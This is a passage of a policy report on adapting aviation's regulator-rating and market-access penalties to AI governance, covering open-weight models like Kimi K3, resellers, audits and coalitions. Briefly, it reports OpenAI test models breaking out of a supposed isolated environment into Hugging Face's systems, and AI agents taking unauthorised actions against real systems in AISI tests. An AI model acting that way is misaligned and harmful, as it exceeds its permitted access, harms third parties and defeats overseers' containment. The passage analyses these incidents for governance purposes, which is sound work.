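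| Penalty | Market's share of revenue | Chance of detection | Expected yearly loss | Does Arvenia comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30% | 50% | $15 million | No |
| Freeze | 30% | 50% | $150 million | No |
| Freeze | 50% | 50% | $250 million | Yes |
| Freeze | 30% | 80% | $240 million | Yes |
| Ban | 30% | 50% | $750 million | Yes |
| Ban | 5% | 50% | $125 million | No |
| Ban | 30% | 10% | $150 million | No |

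A freeze with a 50 per cent chance of detection deters Arvenia at least as much as a ban with a 10 per cent chance. A market that wants to avoid bans can therefore get the same effect by inspecting better, up to a point. For a market with a 30 per cent share, a freeze works only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds.

The freeze may also get stronger over time. If rivals' newer models outperform the Arvenian one and the company loses 60 per cent of its sales in the market in the second year, the expected loss for that year rises to $450 million.

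The calculation favours the method by assuming that the government cares as much about its companies' losses as about its own budget. In Mexico, for example, the finance ministry did not bear the airlines' losses. If the Arvenian government gives company losses only a quarter of the weight of public spending, the $750 million in losses from a ban counts as $187.5 million, and even a ban would not be enough.

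The example also leaves out what Arvenians gain from safer AI at home, which would make compliance more attractive. And it leaves out the possibility that a government cheats by spending $20 million on a regulator that looks convincing for a week, which might work if the assessors can't tell it from a real one.

### Which of aviation's conditions AI meets

Aviation assessors can measure regulators against ICAO's standards, which nearly every government has accepted, but AI assessors have no comparable standards to use. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that there is more disagreement about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. The World Internet Conference notes that the same model can pass one set of tests and fail another.

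Governments could build on existing cooperation in AI testing. An international network of national AI institutes has tested models jointly, and in February 2026 it published the points on which its members agree about automated testing. The World Internet Conference recommends starting with joint evaluations and only later exploring whether countries could accept each other's results. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries it assessed have stable arrangements for recognising foreign certificates and handling cross-border disputes.

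Rating a regulator requires less agreement than rating a model, though. Governments may disagree about how much help with hacking makes a model too dangerous to release, but they can still check whether a regulator has the power to stop a release, whether it receives incident reports and whether it has ever used its powers. These checks would be enough for a basic assessment, although they could not show that the regulator had set the right threshold for stopping a release.

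An airline also has a home state responsible for overseeing it. For an AI company that keeps its model on its own servers, the country where it has its headquarters could take that role. If the company trains the model in another country's data centre, the two governments could divide the duties by agreement, as governments do for leased aircraft. Responsibility is harder to trace for downloadable models. Many of them go through several rounds of modification and redistribution, often across borders, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). If an Arvenian company releases a model, a programmer in a second country removes its safeguards and a company in a third hosts the result, it is unclear which regulator has failed.

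Requests to a foreign AI model are harder to detect than a foreign jet landing, because they look much like other internet traffic. The seller usually has an account and payment details for each customer, so officials could enforce a ban through companies, app stores and cloud providers. However, even a seller willing to comply may not know enough about its customers to do so. Anthropic disabled its two models for everyone in June 2026 because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

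Independent auditing is also weaker in AI than in aviation. ICAO has audited nearly all its members, but AI has no equivalent body, and the methods for checking AI companies are immature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Almost every national evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions covered by the mapping study lacks the power to act on what it finds.

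Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would set standards for private auditing firms and could withdraw their accreditation. If each country had one, foreign assessors could check that body and a sample of its work instead of repeating every audit.

Finally, keeping an unsafe airline out of Europe stops its jets from crashing there. Keeping out an AI service works the same way when the danger is to its users. If a chatbot gives people harmful medical advice, most of them will be safer once their app store removes it. But if a criminal abroad uses an uncertified model to break into a European hospital's computers, a European sales ban would not stop him. Against such harm, restricting market access helps only indirectly, by giving the developer's home country a reason to supervise its companies better.

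### Models that anyone can download

Downloadable models are the hardest case because a government can't recall them. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or change the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave government testers less than two weeks to examine the model before then.

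UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. But it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Neither body had the power to delay the release, and Moonshot, the model's developer, later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

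After a downloadable model is published, websites that host it can delete their copies, which puts off casual users. But people can still store or share the model elsewhere, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Governments also cannot assume that downloadable models are too outdated to be dangerous. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent ones matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

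The best reply is to control the computers that run the models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger from them comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares downloadable models to encryption rather than to uranium centrifuges, because people can copy the models instantly. It concludes that governments should shift their controls to hardware, with safeguards such as independent audits to prevent governments from using those controls for censorship.

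But the amount of hardware is smaller than it sounds. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips

A criminal is unlikely to own 35 H100s, but a company can rent that many from a cloud provider. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 chips, which would let a small operator host the model without a licence. To prevent this, hardware controls would have to cover much smaller operators or require cloud companies to check what their small customers run. Either measure would also bring many harmless users under supervision.

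Market access still gives governments some influence *before* publication. Moonshot also runs an AI assistant under the Kimi name. The government of a large market could bar such paid services from any developer whose home regulator lets it publish untested weights. This would not work on a developer that earns nothing in that market, and it might be expensive for local users. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chinese downloadable models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models.

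### Access through resellers

People already get around restrictions on AI services through resellers. American companies ban the use of their models in China, yet about six tenants of one Beijing office building sell access to them, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. If the EU banned an uncertified model, European resellers could sell Europeans access to it in the same way.

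Leaks of this kind would not remove the foreign government's incentive. Suppose resellers save 10 per cent of the sales that Arvenia would have lost under the ban in the example. The expected loss falls from $750 million to $675 million, which is still more than three times the cost of oversight. Large companies such as banks would mostly obey the ban, because they have little to gain from buying AI from strangers on messaging apps.

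The leaks matter more if the aim is to keep a dangerous tool from a few determined people, because they will pay a reseller for it. Checking customers' identities and penalising commercial resellers would reduce resale. Feldman argues that the US government already has the tools to act against these resellers.

### Harm from models that never reach the market

An AI system can cause harm abroad before its developer has sold it to anyone. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the models. The same month, the British testing institute AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real systems or people in ten of its own test runs. A product ban would not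 have prevented the break-in or any of these actions.

Rating the regulator works better here than testing products. A company with a safe product on sale could still be careless with the next model in its laboratory, and a good home regulator would inspect the laboratory too. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover models that only a company's own staff use. If Arvenia's regulator ignores such models, the larger market can freeze the company's existing services until the regulator starts inspecting them.

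The threat of losing market access would not deter a developer with nothing to sell, such as a private group that trains a model only for its own use. Governments could refuse it chips and cloud computing, but this may work less well over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that controls on computing have only delayed dangerous systems, because better methods let developers build them with less computing power. Chip controls would also not affect the chips a country already has.

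Military and intelligence projects are harder still to cover, since Trager and colleagues' scheme excludes them. Governments would need a separate agreement for them, with its own inspectors.

### Releases that outpace audits

The FAA's last completed reassessment of India took almost a year and a half. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and people change how they use it. A company would probably replace its model more than once during a review as long as India's.

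This is an argument for assessing the regulator, whose law, staff and habits change more slowly than the models do. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the type of check to the speed of change:

- Periodic in-depth audits for governance and safety culture
- Extra reviews after a major release or serious incident
- Continuous automated monitoring for settings that may change daily

They also want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, so that it lapses automatically when those conditions change. A country's rating could work the same way. Arvenia's, for example, would expire early if its regulator lost half its testers or its companies began training a much more powerful kind of model.

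The Kimi K3 case shows that governments can test a model quickly, though the model's hosting setup limited them to a selective set of hacking tests. A good regulator would need access to a model before its launch and the power to postpone that launch. The foreign assessor would check that the regulator had both and had used them.

None of this fully removes the problem, because a regulator can follow every procedure and still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. Aviation inspectors know most of the ways an engine fails and have decades of accident reports to learn from.

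### When the leading AI states are the largest markets

The FAA can put pressure on Mexico because Mexican airlines need American passengers more than the United States needs Mexican airlines. In AI, the countries that most need supervision also have the most power. Of the 164 leading models that *Artificial Intelligence* counted for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, together nine in ten. The two countries also hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

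An American company excluded from a smaller market would still have its customers at home. The American government could also retaliate. It threatened tariffs on countries that taxed digital services. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on AI use, mentions those threats in discussing whether the United States and China could veto smaller countries' AI rules. The American government could also cut off access to the models, as its export order of June 2026 in effect did.

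*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that these countries should stop trying to constrain the leading developers through domestic law. He considers enforcement of the EU AI Act against those developers politically fragile, and thinks governments should focus on how people use AI in their own countries.

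The main reply is that countries could act together. *Position* argues that the United States and China would find it much harder to veto rules adopted by a coalition, and notes that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that democracies jointly make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety. In the Arvenian example, adding a second market with 20 per cent of the revenue would raise the combined share to 50 per cent, enough to make a freeze work. But members would have to keep the freeze in place while their own businesses complained about using older models than their American competitors.

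The mapping study also describes a disagreement among lawyers and researchers about whether rules in one market would make AI safer elsewhere. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. This reply is stronger for changes made in training than for a filter that a company can switch off outside Europe.

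An agreement between the United States and China would probably influence their own conduct more than any rating by outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one in which the two countries would lead a coalition to stop development of AI far more capable than people, and each would independently verify the other's compliance. Such a deal would depend on each side's fear of what the other might build, and market access would matter mainly for bringing in other countries.

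That leaves the countries in between, which have growing AI industries and need foreign customers or chips. None of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping study hosted a frontier developer in July 2026, so the method would have the most power over countries that don't yet build the most dangerous models. It could still be worth using there, because if the United States or China tightened its rules, a company might move its training to a country with a weak regulator, and a bad rating would make that country much less attractive.
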